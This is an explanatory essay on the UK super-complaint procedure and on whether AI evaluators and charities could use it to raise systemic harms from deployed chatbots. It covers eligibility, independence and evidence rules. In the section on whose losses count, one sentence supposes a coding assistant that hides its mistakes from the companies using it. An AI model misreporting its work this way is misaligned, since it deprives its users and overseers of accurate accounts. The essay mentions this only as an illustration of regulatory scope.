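# Super-complaints about AI: how accredited bodies could formally raise systemic harms from deployed models

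## What a super-complaint is and where it came from

In late 2001 the Consumers' Association, the charity behind the magazine *Which?*, complained about private dentistry to the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then the United Kingdom's competition and consumer authority. This was the country's first super-complaint, according to The Lawyer's *Dentistry first to face OFT super-complaint process*. The charity argued that patients did not know what treatment would cost before they had it and could do little but sue if something went wrong, The Independent reported in *Inquiry to examine private dentists' monopoly*.

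A super-complaint is a complaint by an accredited body about a harm affecting many people. A regulator must by law consider and answer it. The harm must be systemic, meaning it comes from a recurring feature of a market, a service or a police force rather than an isolated error. Individuals cannot file one. British law now provides for super-complaints in six areas, most recently online safety. It is still unclear whether the procedure would also suit complaints about AI models, and most of the evidence on that question comes from Britain.

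### The four steps

A super-complaint begins when an organisation submits a written case, with evidence, that some feature of a market or service is harming people. In most of the six areas, a minister names in advance the organisations that may complain, which are called designated bodies. Online safety has no such list. Instead, the communications regulator, Ofcom, decides whether the sender is an "eligible entity" when a complaint arrives.

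The regulator then checks whether the organisation may use the procedure (eligibility) and whether its complaint meets the rules on form, grounds and evidence (admissibility). The minister has already settled eligibility for a designated body, so the regulator can go straight to admissibility. Under the Office of Fair Trading's *Super-complaints* (2003), the guidance for the original procedure, staff also considered at this stage whether another regulator was better placed to act, and they rejected frivolous or vexatious complaints.

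The regulator then investigates, though this stage is usually limited. OFT staff could do their own research, publish a request for information, or approach businesses, trade associations and government departments to test what the complainant had sent. They sought only a reasoned view on whether the complaint justified further action. If it did, the main inquiry followed. This could be a market study, which is a regulator's general inquiry into whether a market works well for consumers, or a market investigation, a deeper inquiry after which the competition authority can impose binding remedies. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which took over the OFT's role, opened a market study into private dentistry in March 2026, a quarter of a century after the first super-complaint, which was on the same subject (CMA, *Private dental services market study*, 2026).

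In the last step, the regulator publishes its response. Section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, which first put the procedure into law, requires the regulator to state within 90 days whether it will act, what it proposes to do, and why. It may lawfully decide to do nothing if it gives its reasons. The OFT's list of possible outcomes ranged from enforcement action to a finding that the complaint was unfounded.

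A super-complaint gives the regulator that receives it no new enforcement powers. The OFT was to respond under its competition or consumer powers, according to the explanatory notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002*. Ofcom warned complainants of the same limit in its *Guidance on super-complaints under the Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), and added that if a problem lay outside its powers, it might only flag the issue to another regulator or to the government.

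A super-complaint does not itself award compensation, though victims may receive it later by another route. In 2005, Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about payment protection insurance, a product that lenders mis-sold alongside loans. The complaint did not require any bank to pay compensation, but the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright traces the large payouts that followed back to it.

### Harm that produces few complaints

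The case for super-complaints starts with the difficulty of detecting harm. *A World Class Competition Regime*, the Department of Trade and Industry's 2001 White Paper on planned legislation, described markets with many consumers where most firms operate in much the same way. Customers in such a market often cannot tell that they are getting a bad deal, because they have nothing better to compare it with. Those who suspect it rarely have the information to build a convincing complaint. Private dentistry fitted this description well, since each patient saw only one dentist's bill. About seven million people regularly had private treatment, The Independent reported in *Call for shake-up of private dentists*.

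In September 2018 Citizens Advice, a charity that gives the public free advice, complained to the CMA that firms charged loyal customers more than new ones for the same service. Shoosmiths' *CMA to investigate loyalty penalty super-complaint* describes how a contract for insurance or a mobile phone rolls over by default and the price gradually rises above what a new customer would pay. Godfrey's *Citizens Advice launches 'super complaint' against loyal customer penalty* reports that the charity put the total extra cost at more than £4 billion a year across five markets, and found that eight people in ten were paying significantly more in at least one of them. A customer could not see this pattern in a single renewal letter, because it appears only when someone compares what old and new customers pay.

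Once someone has detected a harm, they still have to get a busy regulator to look at it. The Department of Trade and Industry expected the OFT's new markets division to complete five full market studies in its first full year, covering the entire economy. An agency with so little capacity has to turn away most of what outsiders bring to it, and it need not explain why unless the law requires it to. If everyone had a right to a reasoned public answer, the agency would be swamped. The super-complaint is a compromise that gives this right to a few organisations and lets the regulator decide what to do next.

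The consumer group Which? (the name the Consumers' Association now uses) has used both a public campaign and a super-complaint to challenge poor practice in insurance. It launched the campaign in summer 2024, aimed at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The FCA did some work, and in July 2025 it published a report on how insurers handle home and travel claims. Which? thought this inadequate because the FCA had named no firms and taken no enforcement action, as the law firm HFW recounts. It filed a super-complaint that September, and the FCA published its response on 18 December, according to MoneySavingExpert (2025). The FCA had already been looking at the issue, but the super-complaint meant it could no longer choose which of Which?'s arguments to respond to, or when.

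In policing, the government was concerned that existing systems had sometimes taken too long to identify serious problems, including widespread child sexual abuse and the improper use of stop-and-search powers. Manchester Community Central, a support body for local charities, relayed this explanation from the Home Office. These harms are very different from an overpriced renewal. The victims may well know that something has happened to them, and may even have complained, but a system that handles complaints one at a time can still miss the links between cases.

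### From section 11 to online safety

The OFT began taking super-complaints informally in 2001, before Parliament had legislated for them, so it had promised to answer the dentistry complaint but had no statutory duty to do so. Section 11 of the *Enterprise Act 2002* created that duty. It allows a designated consumer body to complain about "any feature, or combination of features" that seems to be doing significant harm to consumers in a UK market.

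The section took effect on 20 June 2003, as Pinsent Masons' *Protecting consumers with super-complaints* (2003) reported. The regulators for telecommunications, energy, water, rail and aviation took on the same duty for their own sectors. Ministers did not name the first three bodies that could make super-complaints until July 2004. By then, consumer groups had made informal super-complaints about doorstep selling, care homes and dentistry, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke.

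Parliament then used the *Financial Services Act 2012* to add a similar procedure for financial services to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, with full effect from April 2013. It created another for payment systems in the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) records that Which? used the payments route in September 2016 to complain about scams.

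Policing followed in April 2018, through a new part of the *Police Reform Act 2002*. The Home Office designated 16 organisations, according to *Police super-complaint system* by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales. On 19 June 2023, *The Service Police (Complaints etc.) Regulations 2023* introduced a similar system, with four designated organisations, for the service police, who police the armed forces. Section 169 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for online safety super-complaints, which became possible when *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* took effect on 31 December 2025.

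| Regime | Statute | Who may complain | Receiving regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer markets | *Enterprise Act 2002*, section 11 | Consumer body designated by the Secretary of State | CMA (originally the OFT), or the regulator for the sector |
| Financial services | *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, section 234C | Consumer body designated by the Treasury | FCA |
| Payment systems | *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013*, section 68 | Representative body designated by the Treasury | PSR |
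| Policing | *Police Reform Act 2002*, Part 2A | Body designated by the Home Office | HMICFRS, deciding jointly with the Independent Office for Police Conduct and the College of Policing |
| Service police | Armed Forces Act 2006, with *The Service Police (Complaints etc.) Regulations 2023* | Body designated by the Ministry of Defence | HMICFRS, deciding jointly with the Service Police Complaints Commissioner |
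| Online safety | *Online Safety Act 2023*, section 169 | Eligible entity, with no advance list | Ofcom |

The drafting changed little from one regime to the next. The phrase about a feature or combination of features recurs, nearly intact, in rules covering everything from dentists to police forces. The online safety version differs most from the original because it also covers the conduct of particular companies, and it includes features that present a "material risk" of harm as well as those already causing harm. One organisation can hold rights under several regimes. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a charity that could already complain to the CMA, was due to gain the same right before the FCA and the PSR in March 2026, according to MoneySavingExpert (2026).

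### How it differs from other complaints

An individual complaint asks a firm or public body to put right what happened to one person. Ofcom's *Online safety super-complaints* (2026) states that the regulator can use such complaints to spot trends but has no power to investigate them. An incident report records a particular harmful event, and often the product's developer must file it, whereas a super-complaint comes from outside and concerns a pattern. A whistleblower is an insider who reveals what they have learned at work, often at some personal risk, while a super-complainant is an organisation that relies mostly on evidence it can collect from outside. A collective lawsuit asks a court to order payment to a group of victims. In 2001 the Department of Trade and Industry proposed damages actions by consumer groups as a separate measure from super-complaints.

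### Why the idea might carry over to AI

A deployed model is an AI model that the public or businesses can use, either directly or inside a product such as a customer-service chatbot. An AI evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests models for dangerous, dishonest or harmful behaviour. It typically sends a model many prepared requests and counts how often the behaviour appears in the replies.

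The counting matters because a fault can be rare in each conversation and still common across all users. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines in one conversation out of every 100,000. Someone who talks to it three times a day will meet the fault about once in ninety years. If the service handles 50 million conversations a day, the fault occurs 500 times a day. An evaluator that runs *N* independent test conversations, similar to the ones real users have, will see it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*N*, and that figure passes 95 per cent at roughly 300,000 conversations. No ordinary user will do this. An evaluator with the right software and a budget can. (The developer could also search its own records, of course, just as insurers always knew what they charged their old customers.)

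The AI case therefore resembles the loyalty penalty fairly closely, and it is worse in one respect, because the person who does receive the bad advice may not recognise it when it reads as fluently as good advice. The original design also suits evaluators in a way its drafters can't have had in mind. The Department of Trade and Industry accepted that a complainant might not clearly understand what was causing a failure, provided it brought reasonable evidence that there was one. Evaluators can often show that a model does something without being able to explain why. Ofcom already lists "avatar research", in which investigators run accounts that imitate real users and record what the service shows them, among the methods that could support a super-complaint. Evaluators test chatbots in a similar way.

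The super-complaint's focus on markets is less suited to deployed models. The 2001 draft procedure was for markets that fail consumers, "rather than the activities of particular companies", and the Office of Fair Trading later advised complainants that other legislation might deal better with the conduct of a single firm. A fault in a deployed model will often be specific to one company's product, unless evaluators find it in several rival models and can present it as a feature of the market. The online safety regime allows complaints about a single service, but only if the matter is of particular importance or affects a particularly large number of people.

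A super-complaint about a model would also need to go to a regulator that already had some authority over the model, or at least over the product built around it. Without that authority, the regulator could answer an evaluator's well-prepared complaint on time and with full reasons, but only to explain why it cannot help.

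## Who may complain, and whether AI evaluators would qualify

Designated bodies keep their status unless a minister withdraws it, whereas Ofcom checks the eligibility of online safety complainants each time they complain. Designation favours bodies with a long record. The government designed Ofcom's eligibility criteria partly so that new bodies could qualify, which matters for AI because most organisations that test AI models are only a few years old.

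The table below compares the criteria in the government's guidance for bodies seeking designation in consumer markets (updated in February 2025), the Home Office's *Criteria for Designating Bodies in the Police Super-Complaints System* (2018), and *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025*.

| Test | Consumer markets | Policing | Online safety |
|---|---|---|---|
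| Whom it represents | Consumers "of any description" | The public; it must also work to improve policing | Users of regulated services, the public, or a group of either |
| Independence | Management and control that should make it independent, impartial and honest | Governance that makes it reliably independent; no trade unions or police staff associations | Governance that makes it reliably independent of regulated services |
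| Experience or expertise | Considerable experience, normally at least two years | Considerable experience | Routine and significant contributions, as an expert, to public discussion of online safety |
| Capability | Able to write reasoned super-complaints on a range of issues | Able to carry out the role, handle data safely and work in more than one police area | No separate test |
| Co-operation | Works with regulators and takes account of CMA guidance | Has regard to the inspectorate's guidance | Has due regard to Ofcom's guidance |
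| Further condition | Any trading arm must not control the body | Works with bodies outside the list and, where appropriate, complains for them | None |

### Bodies that a minister names in advance

Under the guidance, an organisation applying to join the consumer list has to provide two years of accounts, its leaders' CVs and outside directorships, and details of any funding from other bodies, including private companies. The minister wants to be sure that it would complain because of harm to consumers, and the guidance gives a complaint made solely for publicity as an example of the wrong motive. The guidance also bars a body from complaining about any market in which its trading arm has a commercial interest, because of concern that charities might use the procedure against their arms' competitors. The minister can withdraw listed status from a body that abuses it, but not merely because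 the body never complains.

*The Enterprise Act 2002 (Bodies Designated to make Super-complaints) (Amendment) Order 2009* listed seven bodies: Which?, Citizens Advice and its Scottish counterpart, the National Consumer Council, the consumer councils for water and for Northern Ireland, and the Campaign for Real Ale, a group for beer drinkers. A 2014 order abolished the National Consumer Council and removed it from the list. The Campaign for Real Ale's inclusion suggests that a designated body can have fairly narrow interests, and under the guidance a "range of issues" may mean different features of a single market. A body concerned only with AI products could therefore apply.

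The first bodies the Treasury named as super-complainants for financial services were Which?, Citizens Advice, the Consumer Council for Northern Ireland and the Federation of Small Businesses, according to Financial Planning Today's *Government confirms financial services super complainants*. The Federation was the first business group to receive super-complainant status.

Joining a list of bodies entitled to complain can take years. The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute applied for consumer status in June 2022 and learned in January 2025 that it had succeeded, according to its chief executive (Undy, 2025, *We're going to be Super-complainers! But what does that mean?*). It had applied at the same time for the right to complain to the FCA. That right took effect on 17 March 2026, three years and nine months later (CMS, 2026, *The Financial Services (Designated Consumer Body and Designated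 Representative Body) Order 2026/124*). Undy attributed some of the delay to a change of government. Even so, if an AI evaluator applied only after finding a serious fault, the developer would probably replace the model before the minister replied.

Consumer Scotland's more recent application shows the process in more detail. This public body, which represents consumers, applied in June 2025, just over three years after it began work in April 2022. *Application for designation as a super-complainant under the Enterprise Act 2002* (2025) answers the published criteria one by one. As evidence of independence, it cites the body's accountability to the Scottish Parliament and the civil service code that binds the body's 37 staff. To show that Consumer Scotland could write complaints on a range of issues, it lists research on subjects including water charges, the postal service, electric vehicles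 and dynamic pricing.

Consumer Scotland expected about £4.4 million in core funding from the Scottish Government for 2025–26, plus money from levies consumers pay through their bills for services such as energy, post and water. Governments administer these levies, so the money should not depend on the goodwill of companies Consumer Scotland might complain about. AI evaluators have no equivalent source of income.

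The government opened a consultation on 7 August 2025 with the Department for Business and Trade's *Consumer Scotland super-complaint application* (2025). Business Companion's *Consultation on Consumer Scotland's super-complaint application* (2025) gives the closing date as 30 October, which allowed the 12 weeks that the guidance prescribes. An order changing the consumer list followed on 9 March 2026 and took effect on 6 April, according to UK Parliament's *Enterprise Act 2002 (Bodies Designated to make Super-complaints) (Amendment) Order 2026* (2026). Parliament's entry does not name the body. The timing suggests that it was Consumer Scotland, but the department's consultation page had not announced a decision in May 2026.

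### Groups outside the police list

The Home Office was more worried than the consumer department about which bodies might qualify. It wanted to exclude organisations that opposed policing in general or had a vested interest, but to admit those that were critical of the police. It excluded trade unions and police staff associations because it wanted complainants to be fully independent of people working in policing. Twelve of the 27 responses to its consultation came from police and crime commissioners or their offices, and only five came from charities. When asked whether the criteria would exclude bodies with legitimate complaints, 33 per cent of those who answered said yes and 38 per cent said no.

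The main concern was small local charities, so the Home Office required every designated body to be willing to complain on behalf of organisations outside the list. It also planned to require any body that refused such a request to give a valid reason in writing or risk losing its status. Applications opened for six weeks on 3 April 2018, and the regulations naming the 16 successful bodies reached Parliament on 25 June, according to the UK Government's *Police super-complaints*.

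The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee later found that none of the 16 bodies on the list specialised in representing people with disabilities, including autism. Fiona Laskaris, whose autistic son Christopher was unlawfully killed in 2016, had suggested to the committee that a super-complaint could examine failures in the treatment of vulnerable adults. In December 2021 the Home Secretary promised to review the list with disability organisations in mind. Nearly two years later the committee's chair was still asking when this would happen, according to a debate transcript on Parallel Parliament.

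The Home Office did make a smaller change that the committee had recommended. On its super-complaints web pages, it now tells designated bodies to work with organisations outside the list and, where appropriate, to complain on their behalf. This had been one of the nine criteria since 2018, so the change publicised an existing duty. A disability charity still has to persuade one of the 16 designated bodies to take up its case.

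### Online safety: a fresh test for each complainant

Most respondents to the government's winter 2023–24 consultation preferred not to have a list of designated organisations, because an organisation set up to deal with a new harm could then complain without waiting for a minister to designate it. Some wanted a list, and others pointed out that proving eligibility each time would burden charities and Ofcom.

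The government first proposed six criteria, including a "strong track record" of publishing high-quality research and another of working with other civil society groups. Critics replied that demanding long experience made little sense when online harms changed so quickly. The UK Government's *Super-complaints eligible entity criteria and procedural requirements* (2025) explains that ministers cut the list to four, dropped the references to experience and track record, and put more of the scrutiny on the complaint itself.

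Charities also told the government that many of them received money or other support from technology companies, sometimes for projects only remotely connected to online safety. The final regulations therefore state that a body can still be independent if it receives funding from a regulated service or includes the service's representative in its governance. Ofcom must consider the governance arrangements as a whole.

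An organisation must explain how it is an expert in some aspect of online safety and how it routinely contributes significantly to public debate. Ofcom must ignore anything the organisation has posted on services where users share content with one another, so a large social media following would not help it qualify.

Ofcom normally has 30 days to decide whether an organisation is eligible. An organisation that passes must still show that it is eligible each time it complains, but for the next five years it can use a shorter procedure, provided that Ofcom has not since found it ineligible. It confirms that the information it gave Ofcom about whom it represents and how it stays independent has not changed, and it provides evidence of its expertise. Ofcom then has 15 days to check.

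Several organisations can complain together, and Ofcom has to vet only the lead organisation. The limit on how often an organisation may complain also applies only to the lead.

### The argument over independence and expertise

Ofcom consulted from 8 September to 3 November 2025 on how it would apply these rules. It received 16 responses: 12 from civil society, three from industry and one from the Scottish Government. Respondents from both industry and civil society wanted changes to the criteria, including TikTok, the Middle Tech Coalition (an industry group), the Antisemitism Policy Trust and, in a joint response, the UK Safer Internet Centre and the online safety charity SWGfL. Proposed changes included requiring organisations to have online safety as a primary purpose, checking their independence from foreign states, and asking for peer-reviewed research as proof of expertise. Ofcom replied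 that it could not change the criteria because they were set in legislation.

Reset Tech, a group that campaigns on the harms of digital platforms, feared instead that a strict test of independence could exclude credible organisations that had worked with platforms. It wanted to know how much funding or partnership would disqualify them. Ofcom set no threshold. It repeated that platform funding was not in itself a bar, and added that collaborating with a company, for example on research, did not in itself undermine independence. It said organisations should disclose any relationship that could create a conflict of interest and explain how they manage it.

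On the expertise criterion, Which? (2025) gave AI as an example of a field where new harms would appear, along with new organisations to deal with them. It feared that such an organisation might have to spend several years building a public record while the harm continued. It also described a charity for older people that discovers an online practice harming its members but has never published anything on online safety. Which? wanted Ofcom to accept expertise in how digital services affect a particular group. Meta objected to the same criterion because the draft did not set out how Ofcom would judge whether a contribution was significant, so its decisions might be inconsistent.

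Ofcom left this part of the guidance unchanged. Organisations without a record in online safety could try to explain how they qualified, but they had to meet all four criteria. Those that failed could still raise their concerns outside the procedure, and Ofcom might consider them. This is a weaker route, because Ofcom would have no duty to give them a reasoned public answer.

The government dropped "track record" so that new organisations could qualify, but then asked for *routine* contributions to public debate, which a new organisation will struggle to show. Which? was right to see a problem, but its estimate of several years may be too pessimistic, because the regulations set no minimum period and an active group could publish a good deal in its first year.

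The rule on joint complaints also drew objections. The Antisemitism Policy Trust wanted Ofcom to vet every organisation that signed a joint complaint, and the Middle Tech Coalition warned that "less valid" groups could otherwise campaign on complaints they could not have made alone. Ofcom replied that the regulations required it to assess only the lead organisation, and it did not change its approach.

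### A technical evaluator inside the laboratory

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

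In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in November with four "embedded assessors": METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

If METR wanted to make a super-complaint about a product built on Claude that fell within Ofcom's remit, the independence test for online safety complaints probably wouldn't stop it. Ofcom accepts in principle that a complainant may even receive funding from a company, and METR could point out that Anthropic has no veto over what it publishes. METR would need to disclose its arrangement with Anthropic and explain how it deals with any conflict of interest. An evaluator with more limited rights to publish would find it harder to show that it was independent.

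AI evaluators would find it harder to qualify under older regimes. The Home Office wanted complainants to be fully independent of people working in policing, and evaluators whose staff have employee-like access to a laboratory come close to what it was trying to exclude. Under the consumer rules, an evaluator that charged developers for testing through a trading arm could not complain about the market it knows best, and one whose main business was testing for developers would have trouble showing that it was independent at all.

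An evaluator could also pass every formal test and still decide to keep quiet. Which? does not need an insurer's permission to study insurance policies, but an embedded evaluator that embarrasses the developer hosting it may lose the access it needs for its work. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners is weakest here, because examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot send them away. Even without a threat, evaluators could find it hard to refuse a developer's request to delay publication, because they know the developer will choose whom to invite next year.

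Evidence is also a difficulty. A complainant must give Ofcom enough information to check its claims, but the strongest evidence may be what the developer wants to redact. Ofcom can issue a formal notice requiring a complainant to provide information, which might help an evaluator hand over findings it had agreed to keep confidential, but the notice would not protect the evaluator's future access.

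These problems are smaller for deployed models than for unreleased ones, because an evaluator can test a deployed model from outside and base a complaint on its replies. The evaluator needs privileged access to examine things like the developer's internal records or models still in development. A complaint based only on outside tests would avoid the redactions, but the evaluator might still worry about offending a company that gives it access for other work.

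It is harder to say whether METR *represents* anybody. Ofcom's examples of representing a group are advising its members, campaigning for them and researching their experiences. METR mostly studies what AI models can do. It could argue that it represents everyone because everyone benefits when it finds a dangerous fault, but everyone also benefits when a laboratory finds bacteria in food, and few people would call that laboratory their representative. METR is also American, and Which? reads the rules as requiring a complainant to represent people in the United Kingdom.

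The consumer guidance is broader on this point. It includes organisations that protect the welfare of the public generally, and it lists promoting high safety standards in goods and services as a typical activity of a consumer body. A nonprofit evaluator that had published safety tests of consumer chatbots for two years, and sold nothing to their developers, would have a credible application.

### Academics and charities

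A university research group would meet the expertise criterion most easily, because it publishes regularly and its members may give evidence to public inquiries or speak to journalists. The group would have to disclose funding from an AI company, but the funding would not disqualify it under the online safety rules. Representation is again the weak point, although less so for a group that studies people. Researchers who interview teenagers about their conversations with chatbots are researching the experiences of a group, which is one of Ofcom's examples. Researchers who measure how often a model makes things up are in much the same position as METR.

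An academic group would also be poorly suited to the designation process. Under the consumer guidance, applicants provide information about their constitution, directors and accounts, and a research group inside a university may have none of its own. The university could apply instead, but it would have to show considerable experience of representing consumers, which is not a university's purpose.

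A consumer charity with no technical staff can easily show whom it represents, and it probably has no ties to an AI developer. The consumer regime does not require it to employ specialists, since the guidance lets applicants rely on outside advice for the economic and competition questions in a complaint. A charity already on the list needs no new designation to complain about AI products. Citizens Advice, for example, could complain to the CMA about a feature of the chatbot market if it had the evidence.

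The same charity might fail Ofcom's test. It would already need expertise in online safety, and Ofcom refused to relax this criterion for the older people's charity in Which?'s example. An AI evaluator could also struggle to meet it, because "online safety matters" means the matters that Ofcom's online safety functions cover. Years of published work on whether models deceive their developers might count for little if none of it concerned services that Ofcom regulates.

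### Whether a joint complaint solves the problem

An evaluator could supply evidence for a complaint led by a charity. For example, a children's charity that often speaks publicly about online safety might learn from parents that a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice about dieting, and an evaluator could measure how often this happens. Ofcom would have to vet only the charity, so nobody would need to decide whether the evaluator represented the public. This works well for representation, provided that the lead organisation is itself an expert in online safety.

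Under the joint procedure, Ofcom does not have to examine the evaluator's ties to the developer, but those ties remain, as does any agreement that lets the developer redact the evaluator's findings. The developer could use an undisclosed relationship to cast doubt on the tests, or a rival firm could accuse the evaluator of going easy on the developer. The evaluator would be wise to disclose its agreements, even though the eligibility rules do not require this of a partner. Letting a charity sign first will give the evaluator little protection against losing access once the evaluator's name appears in the complaint.

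An embedded evaluator does not have to join the complaint. If it publishes a report, the charity can cite it, and another evaluator with no agreement with the developer can repeat whatever tests are possible on the public version of the model. The charity would also get a second opinion on technical work it could not judge for itself.

Evaluators might also be able to complain through a designated body, as designated bodies in the police regime have a duty to work with groups that are not designated. The disability organisations' experience suggests that this duty helps only if a designated body has the time and knowledge to take up another group's complaint. For AI, at least one designated body would need staff who could read an evaluator's results and tell whether they showed a serious fault.

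## What a complaint must prove, and how to prove it about an AI model

A super-complaint must identify a feature or conduct, give reasons to think it is significantly harming people, and support those reasons with evidence the regulator can use. When the complaint is about an AI model, most of that evidence will come from test conversations, so the complainant must also explain what its tests show about real people's conversations.

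### The legal tests

The wording in the table comes from the Office of Fair Trading's guidance; *Part 16A Consumer protection and competition* of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000; the Payment Systems Regulator's *Super-complaints Guidance* (2016); the UK Government's guidance on police super-complaints; and the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The service police have a system similar to the police one.

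| Regime | Subject of the complaint | Link to harm | Whose interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer markets | A feature, or combination of features, of a UK market for goods or services | "is or appears to be significantly harming" | Consumers |
| Financial services | The same, for financial services (or claims management services in Great Britain) | "is, or appears to be, significantly damaging" | Consumers |
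| Payment systems | The same, for services that payment systems provide | "is, or appears to be, significantly damaging" | Anyone who uses the services, including small businesses |
| Policing | A feature, or combination of features, of policing by one or more forces in England and Wales | "is, or appears to be, significantly harming" | The public |
| Online safety | A feature of one or more regulated services, or the conduct of their providers | "is, appears to be, or presents a material risk of" causing significant harm or another significant adverse effect | UK users, the public, or a group of either |

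According to the Office of Fair Trading, the term "market feature" covers the structure of a market, the conduct of its customers, and the conduct of "one or more than one person" who supplies it. The behaviour of one company's AI assistant could therefore count as a feature of the market for assistants, even though the procedure's drafters had whole markets in mind. A complaint doesn't have to show that anyone intended the harm. Under *Part 5 Regulation of payment systems* of the 2013 Act, conduct includes failures to act and other unintentional conduct, and in online safety it includes omissions. This helps people complaining about AI models, because developers often don't know why a model behaves as it does, and an outsider could hardly prove that they meant it to.

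The choice of regime affects whose losses count. The consumer test protects individuals who receive goods or services from a business, and the Office of Fair Trading told complainants to focus on these end consumers rather than business intermediaries. A coding assistant that hides its mistakes from the companies using it would therefore be a poor subject for a consumer complaint. A free chatbot probably falls within the test, because the definition does not mention payment.

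In the Online Safety Act, "harm" means physical or psychological harm. A complaint about a chatbot that costs people money fits more easily under the Act's third ground, which covers any other significant adverse impact. Ofcom reads this ground widely, and its examples include effects on society, threats to democracy and excessive use of a service. Meta objected that this reading was too broad, but Ofcom kept the examples.

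### What "appears to be" does to the burden of proof

A complainant need only show that a feature "appears to be" harming people. It can therefore rely on what an outsider can see, without first completing the investigation it is asking for. The Office of Fair Trading expected "a reasoned case for further investigation", not enough evidence to justify immediate action. The Payment Systems Regulator does not require a complainant to show that anyone has lost out, but one that cannot show this must explain clearly why people are at risk.

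The complainant must still show that the harm appears to be *significant*. In its response to Ofcom's consultation, Which? argued that "significant" was a better word than "serious", which appeared in the introduction to the draft guidance. A harm that is not serious for any one person can still be significant when enough people suffer it. Ofcom kept "serious" in the introduction to make it easier to read, but confirmed that the legal test is "significant". Many faults in AI models would be significant in this way, causing a small loss in each of a very large number of conversations.

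Which? was more worried about proving cause. It gave the example of a recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, that might be directing fraudulent content at particular people. An outside organisation could observe that some groups saw more of this content, but it could not prove that the recommender was to blame without access to the software. Which? asked Ofcom to require a link between feature and harm only "where feasible". Ofcom thought the change unnecessary because complainants do not have to demonstrate causation conclusively, and it cited "appears to be" as one of the phrases that already made this clear.

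An AI evaluator is in the same position as the organisation in that example, since a bad answer could come from the model's training, the developer's hidden instructions or a web page the model has just read. It makes sense to define the feature by what users encounter, such as "the assistant's recommendations to people in debt", and leave the regulator to work out the cause.

The online safety test also covers "material risk", so it allows a complaint about harm that has not yet happened. This particularly suits evaluators, who often find a fault before they find anyone it has harmed. Under the consumer or police test, an evaluator would be wise to look for at least a few real cases before complaining.

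### Complaints about one company

Online safety is the only regime whose statute sets an extra condition for complaints about a single service or provider. The matter must be of particular importance or affect a particularly large number of people. During the UK government's consultation, some groups wanted this condition widened to cover a minority that suffers disproportionately on one platform, but the government replied that regulations could not change the Act.

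Meta found Ofcom's explanation of "particular importance" too abstract, and the OSA Network, a coalition of civil society groups, also wanted a clearer definition. Ofcom declined to give one. It also refused to set a number of users, because a "particularly large number" might mean a large total, a large share of a vulnerable group, or a large share of a service's users. The complainant has to argue the point in each case. *The Online Safety Super-Complaints (Eligibility and Procedural Matters) Regulations 2025* require Ofcom to reject a complaint that fails this test, but let it decide whether to reject one whose evidence falls short.

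An evaluator can avoid the condition altogether by finding the same fault in products from two companies. This is a good reason to test several models, even if the evaluator was worried about only one.

### How much evidence each regulator expects

The Office of Fair Trading asked for a paper setting out the complainant's reasons, with documented facts "wherever possible". An annexe lists 23 kinds of information that might help. Many concern prices, profits and market shares, but others would suit a complaint about an AI product, such as the scale of the loss, the effect on elderly or poor consumers, and any difficulty customers have in judging quality. The office did not expect every complaint to cover the whole list. It would ask the complainant to fill a gap only if the complainant was best placed to do so, and would otherwise get the information itself.

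The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) was less accommodating when it wrote its own rules. One respondent to its consultation argued that a consumer body should be able to complain and rely on the regulator to get the relevant information using its legal powers. The *Summary of feedback received* (2013) records that the FCA refused. It might well make its own enquiries, but it wanted "robust evidence" and enough information to guide them. It also expected complainants to supply figures on firms' prices and profits where these were available and relevant.

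According to UK Government guidance on police super-complaints, "there is no right or wrong amount or type of evidence". Suggested sources include official statistics, inspection reports, academic opinion, letters to and from the police, and minutes from community group meetings. The requirements for setting out the case are stricter. The complainant should list each feature of policing it is complaining about and the resulting harms, identify the police forces responsible, explain how it estimated the harm, and state what it wants to happen.

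Online safety has the most demanding rule. Under the 2025 regulations, a complaint must give Ofcom enough information to check its claims, including the source of the evidence and any findings it quotes. Ofcom must also be able to interpret the evidence for itself and be satisfied that it is relevant, current and objective. (Ofcom's own summary of the rule is "current, reliable and objective", but the word "reliable" does not appear in the regulations.)

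The UK government at first proposed that complainants should have "substantial high-quality evidence" and should show that they had consulted a range of experts or other bodies. One respondent pointed out that this fitted poorly with an Act under which harm need only *appear* to exist, and that Ofcom would have access to far more material than any outsider. Technology companies accepted that they held information complainants lacked, but argued that an unfounded complaint could damage a company's finances and reputation. The government dropped the duty to consult experts but kept a requirement for good-quality evidence, because it wanted super-complaints to do more than flag an issue.

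### The 2025 dispute over evidence

The argument resumed when Ofcom consulted on its guidance in autumn 2025. TikTok wanted a standard "akin to peer reviewed published research", or at least the standard Ofcom sets for its own research. Meta asked for statistically significant, verifiable evidence based on a clear method. But the Marie Collins Foundation, a charity for victims of child sexual abuse involving technology, called the proposed standard "an obstructively high bar", and Reset Tech warned that demanding fully verified documents would exclude many important complaints.

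Ofcom told both sides that the regulations set the standard and that it had no discretion to change it, so it would not ask less of small organisations. It confirmed that qualitative evidence, such as interviews, could meet the standard.

Ofcom did relax its guidance on the age of evidence. The draft suggested that complainants should ideally have collected their evidence in the previous 12 months. Which? replied that a thorough investigation could easily take longer, and that old evidence about a feature was still good if the feature had not changed. The final guidance allows older evidence if the complainant explains why the evidence is still current and how they reached that conclusion.

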